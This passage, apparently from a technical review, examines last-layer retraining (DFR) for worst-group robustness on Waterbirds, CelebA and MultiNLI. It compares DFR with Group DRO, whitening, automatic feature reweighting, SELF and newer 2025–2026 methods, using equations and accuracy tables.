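Using the original data was worse on all three benchmarks, and a shortage of examples can't explain this for CelebA or MultiNLI. The CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men, enough for 5,548 balanced examples per fit instead of 728. Each MultiNLI fit could use 9,126 examples instead of 3,678. This version did worse even though Kirichenko and colleagues tuned an extra setting for it, the relative weight of the classes.

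The problem is that the extractor has already fitted these examples. During the first training run, the network can lower its loss on the 56 waterbirds on land by memorizing details of individual photographs. Afterwards, the features of these 56 images resemble those of other waterbirds more closely than the features of a new waterbird on land would. A last layer fitted to them may rely on memorized details that are absent from new images. Training also puts less pressure on the layer to reduce the weight on the background, because these images are already easy to classify.

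Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by plotting the features along the two directions in which they vary most. The minority groups in held-out data overlapped with the same groups in the test set, while those in reused training data were clearly shifted away from them.

The third row of the table reports a stronger test. Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first training run, then refitted the last layer on balanced subsets of the full training set, so the extractor had never seen the minority examples used in the refit. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, about the same as with held-out data. It rose by 1.5 points on MultiNLI. It didn't improve on Waterbirds, possibly because the smallest training group allows only 224 examples per fit, compared with 532 from the validation set.

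The evidence against neural collapse seems at first to conflict with this explanation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* measured the ratio of the spread of features within each class to the distance between class averages. Under neural collapse, this ratio would be close to zero on the training set and much larger on held-out data. The ratio stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual training, and the training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other.

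But the ratio pools all the examples in a class. Waterbirds on land make up only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set, so their features could shift considerably without changing the ratio much. The result therefore doesn't rule out memorization of the rare groups.

LaBonte and colleagues made a similar comparison, balancing classes instead of groups. Refitting the last layer on data that the network had already seen left worst-group accuracy within 2 points of ordinary class-balanced training on all three benchmarks. Refitting on a slice held out from the training set raised it to 77.4% on Waterbirds and 73.0% on CelebA, gains of 4.8 and 6.7 points. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.0%, and they suggest this was because holding out the slice left too little data for the first training run. DFR avoids this problem on the benchmarks because its held-out examples come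 from a separate validation set, but someone with a single pool of data would have to train the network on less of it.

### A minibatch version

LaBonte and colleagues also rewrote DFR to fit into an ordinary training program. They train the last layer by stochastic gradient descent (or AdamW, a variant of it, for text), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples and so avoids saving all the features to disk. They use an L2 penalty of fixed strength, so there is no C to choose. They keep all the examples in the reweighting set and draw each batch so that every group is equally likely, instead of averaging fits on balanced subsets.

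They found that L1 and L2 performed similarly, which they attribute to gradient descent. Under L1, each step moves a small weight toward zero by a fixed amount, so the weight overshoots and hovers around zero. Kirichenko and colleagues use a method that solves the L1 problem more exactly and can set weights to zero. The two findings are therefore compatible, because L1 can help when the fitting method produces sparse weights but otherwise loses its main advantage over L2.

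Gradient descent may also have less need for a penalty because it stops early. Without a penalty, it gradually approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that the last layer was still some way from that limit after ten times the usual number of steps. Like a penalty, stopping early keeps the weights from growing to fit every example closely.

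Sampling each group with equal probability could lower worst-group accuracy. On the full CelebA validation set, this makes each blond man appear 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer this way, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. On Waterbirds, where the validation groups are closer in size, it was 89.2%, compared with 92.9%. The researchers also changed the fitting method in these runs, so sampling may not account for the whole difference.

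LaBonte and colleagues compared sampling with a single balanced subset in their version of the method and found a gap of only 1.1 points on CelebA. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, which shares two authors with that work, later found that subsets consistently outperformed sampling on that dataset. Repeating a few examples many times probably does the most harm when the layer trains long enough, or with large enough steps, to memorize them.

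The table shows the worst-group accuracies that different versions of DFR have produced, with the spread between runs.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 74.7 ± 0.7% |
| Original method, as LaBonte and colleagues cite it | 91.1 ± 0.8% | 89.4 ± 0.9% | 72.6 ± 0.3% |
| LaBonte and colleagues, balanced batches | 92.4 ± 0.9% | 87.0 ± 1.1% | 70.8 ± 0.8% |
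| LaBonte and colleagues, one balanced subset | 91.6 ± 1.9% | 88.1 ± 1.0% | 68.3 ± 1.8% |

On the image datasets, the versions differ by at most 2.4 points. On MultiNLI they differ by up to 6.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 8.8-point gain that Kirichenko and colleagues got from DFR on that dataset. Part of this gap may come from the amount of data, because LaBonte and colleagues fit the layer on half the validation set and use the other half to choose settings. Each group also trained its own networks.

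### Whitening the features first

In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues proposed changing the features before the fit. Standardization gives every feature the same variance but leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening removes those as well. It finds the directions in feature space along which the data vary independently of each other, then rescales each direction to have variance 1. If the covariance matrix of the features is UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances λₖ, the whitened features are

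z′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (z − mean)

Correlations between features matter because the L2 penalty for using a signal is smaller when many features carry it. Suppose 100 standardized features respond identically to the background, while one responds to the bird. To add 1 to the score, a classifier can give the bird feature a weight of 1, for a squared-weight penalty of 1, or give each background feature a weight of 0.01, for a total penalty of 0.01.

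In general, the L2 penalty equals Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, where vₖ is the classifier's weight on direction k after whitening. High-variance directions are therefore penalized less, and fitting the classifier to whitened features makes the penalty the same for all directions. In this example, the L1 penalty is 1 either way, so L1 doesn't favor the background, which may be another reason L1 helps DFR.

Whitening also changes which classifier has the widest margin. On whitened data, the widest-margin classifier is the one with the smallest sum of squared margins among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This criterion penalizes a classifier that relies heavily on the background, because such a classifier gives most examples margins larger than they need.

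For the toy problem with the oversized spurious coordinate, Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that result from whitening in large samples. With the values used in that problem, the core coordinate contributes about 46 times as much to the score as the spurious one, even though the two disagree in only 10% of the training examples.

The calculation becomes unreliable when there are few examples, because some directions appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by a tiny number inflates their noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use an estimator that adjusts each variance to correct for the small sample. In the toy problem, whitening without this correction did poorly when there were about as many noise features as examples. On the benchmarks, the correction made no statistically significant difference.

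They first tested whitening without DFR. They fitted a class-balanced logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the features of the original training set, using no group labels, even to choose the penalty. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and 23.6 points over standardized ones. It also helped on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant.

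Each comparison used the same network and training examples, so the 23.6-point difference came only from the preprocessing and the fit. A low score after a refit can therefore mean that the fitting method was unsuitable, even if the features contain the information. The result also complicates the idea that ordinary training underweights the core feature because the shortcut predicts the label so well. Whitening did not change how well the shortcut predicted the label, yet the classifier did much better on the minority groups once high-variance directions were no longer easier to use.

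Variance doesn't fully explain the results, though. Standardization made the classifier rely less on high-variance directions than the raw features did, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 10 points lower. So it must also matter which directions lose influence. On MultiNLI, whitening shifted the classifier toward low-variance directions without improving worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that a classifier may need it to judge entailment.

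Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds over both raw and standardized features, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues think those two datasets left less room for improvement because DFR already relied much less on high-variance directions there.

The experiment measured the Waterbirds gain from whitening with an unusually small reweighting set. Its validation split has the same skewed proportions as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land instead of the standard 133, so each balanced fit used 52 examples instead of 532. The experiment also used an L2 penalty instead of the original L1. Whitening might add much less to DFR with the standard split and an L1 penalty.

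## How close it comes to full robust training

Unlike last-layer retraining, Group DRO uses group labels to train every layer, so it could learn better features. If last-layer retraining nearly matches its accuracy, either ordinary training already learned features about as good, or Group DRO improved accuracy without learning better features.

### How Group DRO works

In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues applied it to these benchmarks in 2019, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

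θ_DRO = argmin over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Recomputing every group's loss at each step would be slow, so the algorithm works with an equivalent problem:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

The weights q_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. The two problems have the same solution because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

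After drawing an example from group g with loss ℓ, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size, and rescales all the group weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network with a gradient step on that example, scaled by q_g. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, one has a loss of 2.0, the others each have a loss of 0.1, and η_q is 0.01. After 100 examples from each group at those losses, the high-loss group's weight has grown from 25% to 69%. If its loss later falls below the others', its weight shrinks again.

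These updates need a group label for every training example, although the finished network doesn't need one to make a prediction.

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance by sampling every group equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this on the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for Group DRO. They also proved that when the loss is convex, the Group DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights. This applies to a last layer fitted by logistic regression, but not to a whole network. DFR's equal weights are a reasonable guess for the last layer, but they aren't guaranteed to be the right ones.

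### Why it needs strong regularization

The worst-group objective has little effect on a network that can fit all its training data, because every group's loss then approaches zero. With standard settings, Group DRO classified at least 99% of the worst training group correctly on all three benchmarks. On new CelebA images, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's, and on MultiNLI it was less than a percentage point higher than ERM's.

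Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping training early or by putting a strong L2 penalty on its weights, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. ERM doesn't benefit in the same way. Under the strong penalties, it kept average loss low by allowing high loss on the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA.

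Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. A group adjustment allows for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the small group.

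The table shows worst-group test accuracy for Group DRO under each setting.

| Group DRO setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Strong L2 penalty and size adjustment | 90.5% | 87.8% | – |
| Early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Best of a wider search | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. Group DRO is therefore hard to run well, and comparing DFR with a poorly tuned version makes DFR look better than it is.

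### The 2022 comparison

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with the best of these results. Their Group DRO figures are identical to those from 2019, so they appear to have compared new DFR runs with older Group DRO runs.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| | mean | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
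| | mean | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| | mean | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

Dividing DFR's gain over ERM by Group DRO's gain over ERM gives the share of Group DRO's gain that the refit recovers. This share is 109% on Waterbirds (18.0/16.5), 99% on CelebA (41.4/42.0) and 75% on MultiNLI (8.8/11.8). The shares change little, to 105%, 99% and 73%, if the baseline is instead the ERM scores that Sagawa and colleagues measured in their own search.

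Small test groups limit how much these differences mean. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group for both methods, the 0.6-point difference is about one photograph. The 1.5-point difference on Waterbirds is about 10 of the 642 waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, the 3.0-point difference is about 27 of the 886 entailment pairs with a negation word, or roughly one and a half times the standard error of the difference if the two methods' errors are independent. Only MultiNLI therefore shows much sign of a shortfall, and the evidence for it here is moderate.

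### How much the implementation matters

Later runs changed the scores for both DFR and Group DRO. LaBonte and colleagues compared their own version of DFR with earlier results for DFR and for Group DRO with early stopping, both of which match those of Izmailov and colleagues. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report another set of Group DRO scores in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, a paper on a newer whole-network method. Among these, the image scores, and apparently the MultiNLI score too, come from a 2023 benchmark study.

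The table gives DFR's worst-group accuracy minus Group DRO's, in points.

| DFR runs | Group DRO runs | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Sagawa and colleagues | +1.5 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues | +1.7 | −3.6 | −2.7 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | quoted by Park and colleagues | +14.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

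The comparison in the second row is the best controlled, because one team ran both methods on the same networks. Its recovery shares are 102%, 97% and 85%.

Group DRO's score on MultiNLI varies from 73.5% to 77.7% between teams, a bigger difference than any gap in that column. Depending on which teams' scores are compared, DFR could be anywhere from 1.2 points ahead of Group DRO to 6.9 points behind. A single recovery share for MultiNLI is therefore not very informative.

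DFR's 14.3-point lead on Waterbirds reflects Group DRO's tuning more than DFR's own performance. Group DRO scored 78.6% in that comparison, close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings. Park and colleagues list search ranges, following the 2023 study, for the learning rate, batch size and step size for the group weights, but not for the strength of the L2 penalty or the size adjustment. Changing those two settings raised Sagawa and colleagues' result from 76.9% to 90.5%. Jo and colleagues' 90.6% on the original labels also suggests that 78.6% is not a fair measure of Group DRO.

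### Refitting the last layer of both networks

Izmailov and colleagues ran a sharper test. They applied the same DFR procedure to ERM and Group DRO networks, so any remaining advantage for Group DRO would have to come from its feature extractor. They ran it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the refit. (Some of the Waterbirds figures differ by 0.1 points from those quoted earlier, because the paper's main text and its detailed results disagree slightly.)

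| First training | Waterbirds before | Waterbirds after | CelebA before | CelebA after | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 70.1% | 71.8% |

Before the refit, Group DRO with early stopping led ERM by 21.8 points on Waterbirds, 46.6 on CelebA and 6.0 on MultiNLI. Afterwards it trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by 1.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI, so nearly all of its lead had come from the last layer. The refit also barely changed the Group DRO networks' scores, which suggests that Group DRO had already found a last layer about as good as the one DFR fits.

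The bottom row, where Group DRO trained for the full number of passes, supports the same conclusion. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was no better than ERM's, but refitting the last layer raised it to 88.2%. On CelebA, the refit raised it by 24 points, to within a point of the early-stopped network. Group DRO needs early stopping to score well, and early stopping seems mainly to protect the last layer. On Waterbirds, the features do get slightly worse during long Group DRO training, but much less than the accuracy without a refit does.

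Izmailov and colleagues also tried a simpler form of robust training, sampling each group equally often, and it fared no better. On CelebA it gave 49.1% before the refit and 85.4% after it, 4 points below the refit on ERM features. With early stopping, it gave 83.7% before the refit and 89.8% after it.

A refit gives only a lower bound on how well a linear layer could do with the features, as the small drop for Group DRO on Waterbirds shows. If roughly 500 balanced examples were too few to train a last layer to more than about 90%, good and excellent features would get the same score. The limit on Waterbirds must be higher than that, because the same procedure reached 97.2% with a larger network pretrained on more images.

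Tuning is unlikely to explain the result either. Izmailov and colleagues tried more than two dozen Group DRO settings on Waterbirds and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy, while they used a default configuration for ERM. But they measured that accuracy before refitting the last layer, so they may have missed a setting that produced better features with a worse last layer.

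The test is weakest on MultiNLI, where the Group DRO network scored 73.5%, compared with 77.7% for the one that Sagawa and colleagues trained. The test shows that ERM's features are about as good as those of the weaker network, but it does not show whether the stronger network had better ones.

### Different data and different labels

DFR has an advantage because it fits its last layer to the validation data, but it needs group labels only for that set, while Group DRO also needs them for the training set. The table lists how many group labels each method needs and how many examples from the smallest group it can use for fitting.

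| Dataset | Labels, Group DRO | Labels, DFR | Smallest group, Group DRO | Smallest group, DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 5,994 | 1,199 | 56 | 133 |
| CelebA | 182,637 | 19,867 | 1,387 | 182 |
| MultiNLI | 288,637 | 82,462 | 1,521 | 613 |

DFR uses 11% to 29% as many group labels as Group DRO. It also has far fewer minority examples to fit on CelebA and MultiNLI, but more than twice as many on Waterbirds. Waterbirds is the only dataset where DFR beats Group DRO, so the extra minority examples may partly explain that win.

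DFR recovers a smaller share of Group DRO's gain on two of the three benchmarks when the two methods use the same data. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subsets from the original training set, DFR recovered 93% of the gain on Waterbirds, 80% on CelebA and 47% on MultiNLI. Part of that drop comes from memorization. When they left the minority groups out of the first training run, DFR recovered 91%, 100% and 60%. This version used only training examples and group labels that Group DRO also uses. On CelebA, it matched Group DRO even though its feature extractor wasn't trained on any of the blond men from the benchmark's training set.

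Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, froze the features of a network they had trained with a new method and fitted a balanced last layer on either training or validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, it was 87.6% and 89.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues lost only 2.7 points on Waterbirds by reusing the training data, perhaps because they used an L1 penalty and tuned the weight of each class. Either way, DFR's Waterbirds score depends on examples that Group DRO never trains on.

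Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), a 2022 method, trains the whole network but has the same group labels as DFR. It uses the labeled validation data to guess the groups of the training examples, then trains with Group DRO using those guesses. In Kirichenko's comparison, SSA's worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 76.6% on MultiNLI. DFR was 3.9 points higher on Waterbirds, but 1.5 lower on CelebA and 1.9 lower on MultiNLI. So DFR's shortfall on MultiNLI doesn't come only from having fewer labels.

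DFR also takes less compute to tune than Group DRO, because trying each setting requires refitting only the last layer, not training the whole network again. One Group DRO run takes less than 5% longer than an ordinary run with the same number of epochs, so nearly all the extra compute comes from the search over settings.

### The loss in mean accuracy

On data with the same group proportions as the training set, DFR raises the error rate from 1.9% to 5.8% on Waterbirds and from 4.7% to 8.7% on CelebA, but only from 17.2% to 17.9% on MultiNLI. Full robust training with Group DRO raises it by similar amounts, to 6.5%, 7.1% and 18.6%.

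As in the two-feature example, some loss is unavoidable when the shortcut carries real information. There is less to lose on MultiNLI, where negation words are rare. On CelebA, the change in class proportions probably causes part of the loss. Half the examples in DFR's balanced set are blond, compared with 15% of the training set, so the refitted layer predicts "blond" more often and makes more mistakes on the non-blond majority.

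DFR's mean accuracy compares worst with that of other methods on CelebA. Group DRO has about the same worst-group accuracy as DFR there, but its mean accuracy is 1.6 points higher, and SSA's is 1.5 points higher. On MultiNLI, DFR's mean accuracy is 0.7 points above Group DRO's and 2.2 above SSA's. The choice between the methods depends on how much accuracy on the common groups someone would trade for accuracy on the rare ones.

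### Newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues' method, SCER, trains the whole network with a worst-group loss plus two extra terms. During training, it computes each group's average feature vector. The difference between the averages of groups with the same label but different backgrounds gives a spurious direction, and the difference between those with the same background but different labels gives a core direction. The extra terms penalize variation along the spurious direction that the classifier uses and reward separation along the core direction. These terms can change the features, whereas refitting the last layer leaves them fixed.

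*ProME* doesn't use group labels for the training set. After training the network briefly in the ordinary way, it measures how much closer each example's features are to the average for its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the examples at the median of this score, then penalizes the network for treating the two halves differently. Finally, it refits the last layer on group-balanced validation data, much as DFR does.

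These papers use the same pretrained networks and training set sizes as the older work. Their use of group labels differs, so the table lists it beside the worst-group accuracies.

| Method and source | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| DFR, Izmailov and colleagues | validation | 91.1% | 89.4% | 72.6% |
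| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | training, validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO, Izmailov and colleagues | training, validation | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| SCER, Park and colleagues | training, validation | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% |
| ProME, Wang and colleagues | validation | 93.1% | 89.3% | – |

SCER's scores are close to the best Group DRO result on each dataset, although they look like a large advance beside the 78.6% that Park and colleagues quote for Group DRO on Waterbirds. SCER is 0.2 points behind the best result on Waterbirds, 0.8 ahead on CelebA and 0.9 behind on MultiNLI, so the standard DFR has to meet has risen little since 2022. The clearest change is on CelebA, where SCER is 2.0 to 3.1 points ahead of DFR. Refitting SCER's last layer would help show whether that lead comes from better features.

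Mean accuracies are harder to compare. Park and colleagues report an average of 84.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, compared with 98.1% in Kirichenko's results, so they almost certainly use a plain average over the test images instead of weighting by the training proportions. The CelebA and MultiNLI test sets have roughly the training proportions, so their averages should be comparable. SCER averages 92.7% on CelebA, 1.4 points above DFR, and 80.4% on MultiNLI, 1.7 points below DFR.

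*ProME* beats DFR by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on CelebA, but Wang and colleagues took the DFR scores from the 2022 paper instead of running DFR again. Their method's score on Waterbirds also varies by more than either lead, from 93.1% in the main comparison to 90.3% in a set of matched runs.

Wang and colleagues ran a more informative, matched comparison. They trained four variants of the first stage on Waterbirds, then refitted the last layer of each in the same way. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%, a spread of 12.2 points. Afterwards it ranged from 90.3% to 91.6%, a spread of 1.25 points, which is within the variation between runs.

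One variant set the robustness penalty to zero. The two halves of the data are equal in size, so averaging their losses then gives the ordinary average loss, and the variant amounts to ERM with an unusual classifier. It scored 73.0% before its last layer was refit and 90.7% after, while the full method scored 78.9% and 90.3%. As in Izmailov's experiment four years earlier, robust training improved the original score, but the gain disappeared after the refit.

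On CelebA, when the network was frozen mattered more. Retraining the last layer of a single checkpoint gave 86.9%, while doing so for several checkpoints and keeping the best on validation data gave 89.3% to 89.9%. That gain of at least 2.4 points is larger than *ProME*'s 1.0-point lead over DFR, so the lead could come from having several networks to choose from.

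## What balanced data means, and retraining without group labels

DFR retrains the last layer on new examples, with classes of equal size and a shortcut that no longer predicts the label. The argument that core features are merely underweighted depends on how much of the gain comes from breaking the link between the shortcut and the label. Most of the evidence on this comes from attempts to retrain without group labels, which are expensive to collect and unavailable for a shortcut nobody has noticed.

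### Group balance, class balance and weighting

A group-balanced set has equal numbers from every group, so the spurious feature carries no information about the label. A class-balanced set has equal numbers from every class, but the groups within each class keep their original proportions. The table gives the smallest group's share of the data in each case.

| Data | As it is | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
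|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, training | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Waterbirds, validation | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, validation | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI, validation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

On the Waterbirds validation set, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because half the birds in each class are on land. On CelebA, class balancing makes half the examples blond, but 94% of the blond people are still women. The odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men, before and after balancing. Guessing from gender alone would be right for 72% of the class-balanced examples, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, so gender is still a useful shortcut.

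Class balancing can still improve accuracy on blond men. When a logistic regression describes the data well, changing the class proportions changes only its offset b. For the CelebA validation set, balancing adds ln(16,811/3,056), or 1.70, to everyone's score for "blond". Some blond men then cross the cutoff, but the weights on gender stay the same, so the improvement doesn't come from relying less on the shortcut.

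An engineer can produce either kind of balance by discarding examples from the larger groups or classes, or by giving examples from the smaller ones more weight in the loss. With weighting, retraining the last layer minimizes Σᵢ μᵢℓᵢ, where μᵢ is the weight on example i and ℓᵢ is its loss. Weights inversely proportional to group size give every group the same total weight, but increasing the weight on ten photographs of blond men doesn't add any new examples of blond men. Weights can also be based on something other than group labels, so this method can be used when group labels are unavailable.

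### Class-balanced retraining

To compare the kinds of balance, LaBonte and colleagues trained networks with class-balanced batches, then refitted the last layer on half the validation set using unbalanced, class-balanced, or group-balanced batches. As a baseline, they also trained a network on the training set and the same half of the validation set together, without refitting.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
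|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| Refit without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced refit | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced refit (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds, the class-balanced refit matches DFR, as expected when class balance and group balance coincide. On CelebA, class balance adds 32 points to the unbalanced refit, and group balance adds another 13. On MultiNLI, the classes were already equal, so class balancing changes nothing. The refit leaves worst-group accuracy at 64.7%, 4.5 points below what the network reaches when trained on the same examples.

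The CelebA result complicates the usual reading of DFR. A network trained without balancing scored 44.1%. Refitting its last layer on class-balanced data gave 71.1%, and refitting it on a small group-balanced set instead gave 88.7%. Class balance alone therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gain, though this fraction is rough because the two refits used different amounts of data. Much of DFR's success on CelebA thus seems to come from correcting for rare classes, a remedy Kang and colleagues had found in 2019. The remaining 18 points required data in which blond hair was no longer correlated with being female.

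In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues varied the share of a fixed-size reweighting set that came from the worst groups. The balanced CelebA set had 92 people from each group. Replacing 69 of the blond men with blond women lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.7% to 78.2%, still 34 points higher than with ordinary training. With only two or three blond men left, worst-group accuracy was 61.1%.

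The two-feature example shows why partial balance can help a lot. If the minority groups are r times the size of the majority groups, the best weight on the spurious feature is −ln r. Worst-group accuracy is 31% at r = 0.05, 58% at r = 0.2 and 84% at r = 1, so raising r from 0.05 to 0.2 gives about half the total gain.

Waterbirds was more sensitive to balance. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% with full balance to 73.6% with a quarter of the minority examples. With a fortieth, it fell to 53.5%, far below the original network's 72.4%. Those last fits had almost no minority examples, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the drop is evidence that fresh data alone isn't enough, because refitting on new images in which the shortcut still worked did harm. On MultiNLI, the same change in balance lowered worst-group accuracy only from 68.3% to 67.3%.

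### Automatic feature reweighting

A biased network's own mistakes can indicate which examples belong to the minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trained a network on 80% of the training set and refitted its last layer on the other 20%, which had the same skewed groups. They set each held-out example's weight to

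μ ∝ β_y · exp(−γp)

Here p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, γ is a tuned constant, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. Setting γ to zero gives class-balanced retraining. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one from the same class at p = 0.95. The refit also penalizes the squared distance between the new last-layer weights and the old ones, which limits how much it can worsen predictions on other examples to improve them on the hard ones.

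The method needs held-out data because the network fits nearly all its training examples, including those from minority groups. On new images, a network that relies on the background gives waterbirds on land a low p, which raises their weights. With γ = 4.4 on Waterbirds, landbirds on land got 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water got 15%, and the two groups of waterbirds got 31% each. All four shares are fairly close to 25%, even though nobody had labeled the backgrounds in the fitting data.

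This balance relies on very few images. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, and those 11 images carry 31% of the weight. The standard formula for effective sample size is 1/Σμᵢ², where the weights μᵢ add up to 1. With these group shares, the 959 held-out images are equivalent to at most about 100 equally weighted ones.

Automatic feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds and MultiNLI scores are within 3 points of DFR's 2022 results, even though the refit used only data as imbalanced as the training set. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels on the validation set to choose γ, the penalty and when to stop. On Waterbirds, five labeled examples were enough for nearly the full gain, whereas DFR fitted to five examples did worse than ordinary training.

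On CelebA, the approach doesn't have enough information to balance blond men and women. Blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 in the training set, so to balance them, the average blond man would need 16 times the weight of the average blond woman. At γ = 4, that corresponds to a gap in p of about 0.7, for example 0.2 for men and 0.9 for women. The network's predictions for the two groups overlap too much to produce that gap. Raising γ puts more weight on the worst-predicted blond people, but many of them are women.

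Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better formula for the weights would solve the problem. They trained a small neural network solely to balance the groups, choosing weights from the first network's predictions and the correct labels, but this also failed on CelebA. When they set the weights using the true group labels, refitting on the same held-out set reached up to 86%. The features were the same in both cases, so the shortfall came from not knowing which blond people were men.

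### Selective last-layer finetuning

LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which trains on a few useful examples instead of weighting all of them. SELF compares the trained network with a copy saved early in training and picks the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. It then obtains class labels for these examples and trains the last layer on them with class-balanced batches, starting from the layer's old weights instead of new ones to reduce overfitting.

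Disagreement can point to minority examples because the two copies may rely on the shortcut to different degrees, and it doesn't matter which relies on it more. Suppose the later network puts 0.5 more weight on the background and 0.5 less on the bird. For an image where the bird contributes +1.0 and the background +0.8, the changes nearly cancel, and the scores differ by 0.1. If the background contributes −0.8 instead, the changes add up, and the scores differ by 0.9. LaBonte and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear last layer whose features are the same in both copies.

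SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.4%, 87.0% and 70.8% for DFR in the same study. It is less clear why SELF works. The next table compares ways of choosing the examples, including at random. "Share" is the percentage of chosen examples that come from the worst groups, which would be 25% on CelebA and 33% on MultiNLI in a group-balanced set.

| How SELF chose examples | CelebA: share | CelebA: accuracy | MultiNLI: share | MultiNLI: accuracy |
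|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | about 1% | 80.2% | about 2% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss, final network | 25% | 83.0% | 4% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss, early copy | 7% | 80.4% | 20% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement when last-layer units switch off at random | 13% | 85.7% | 3% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement with early copy | 2% | 83.9% | 4% | 70.7% |

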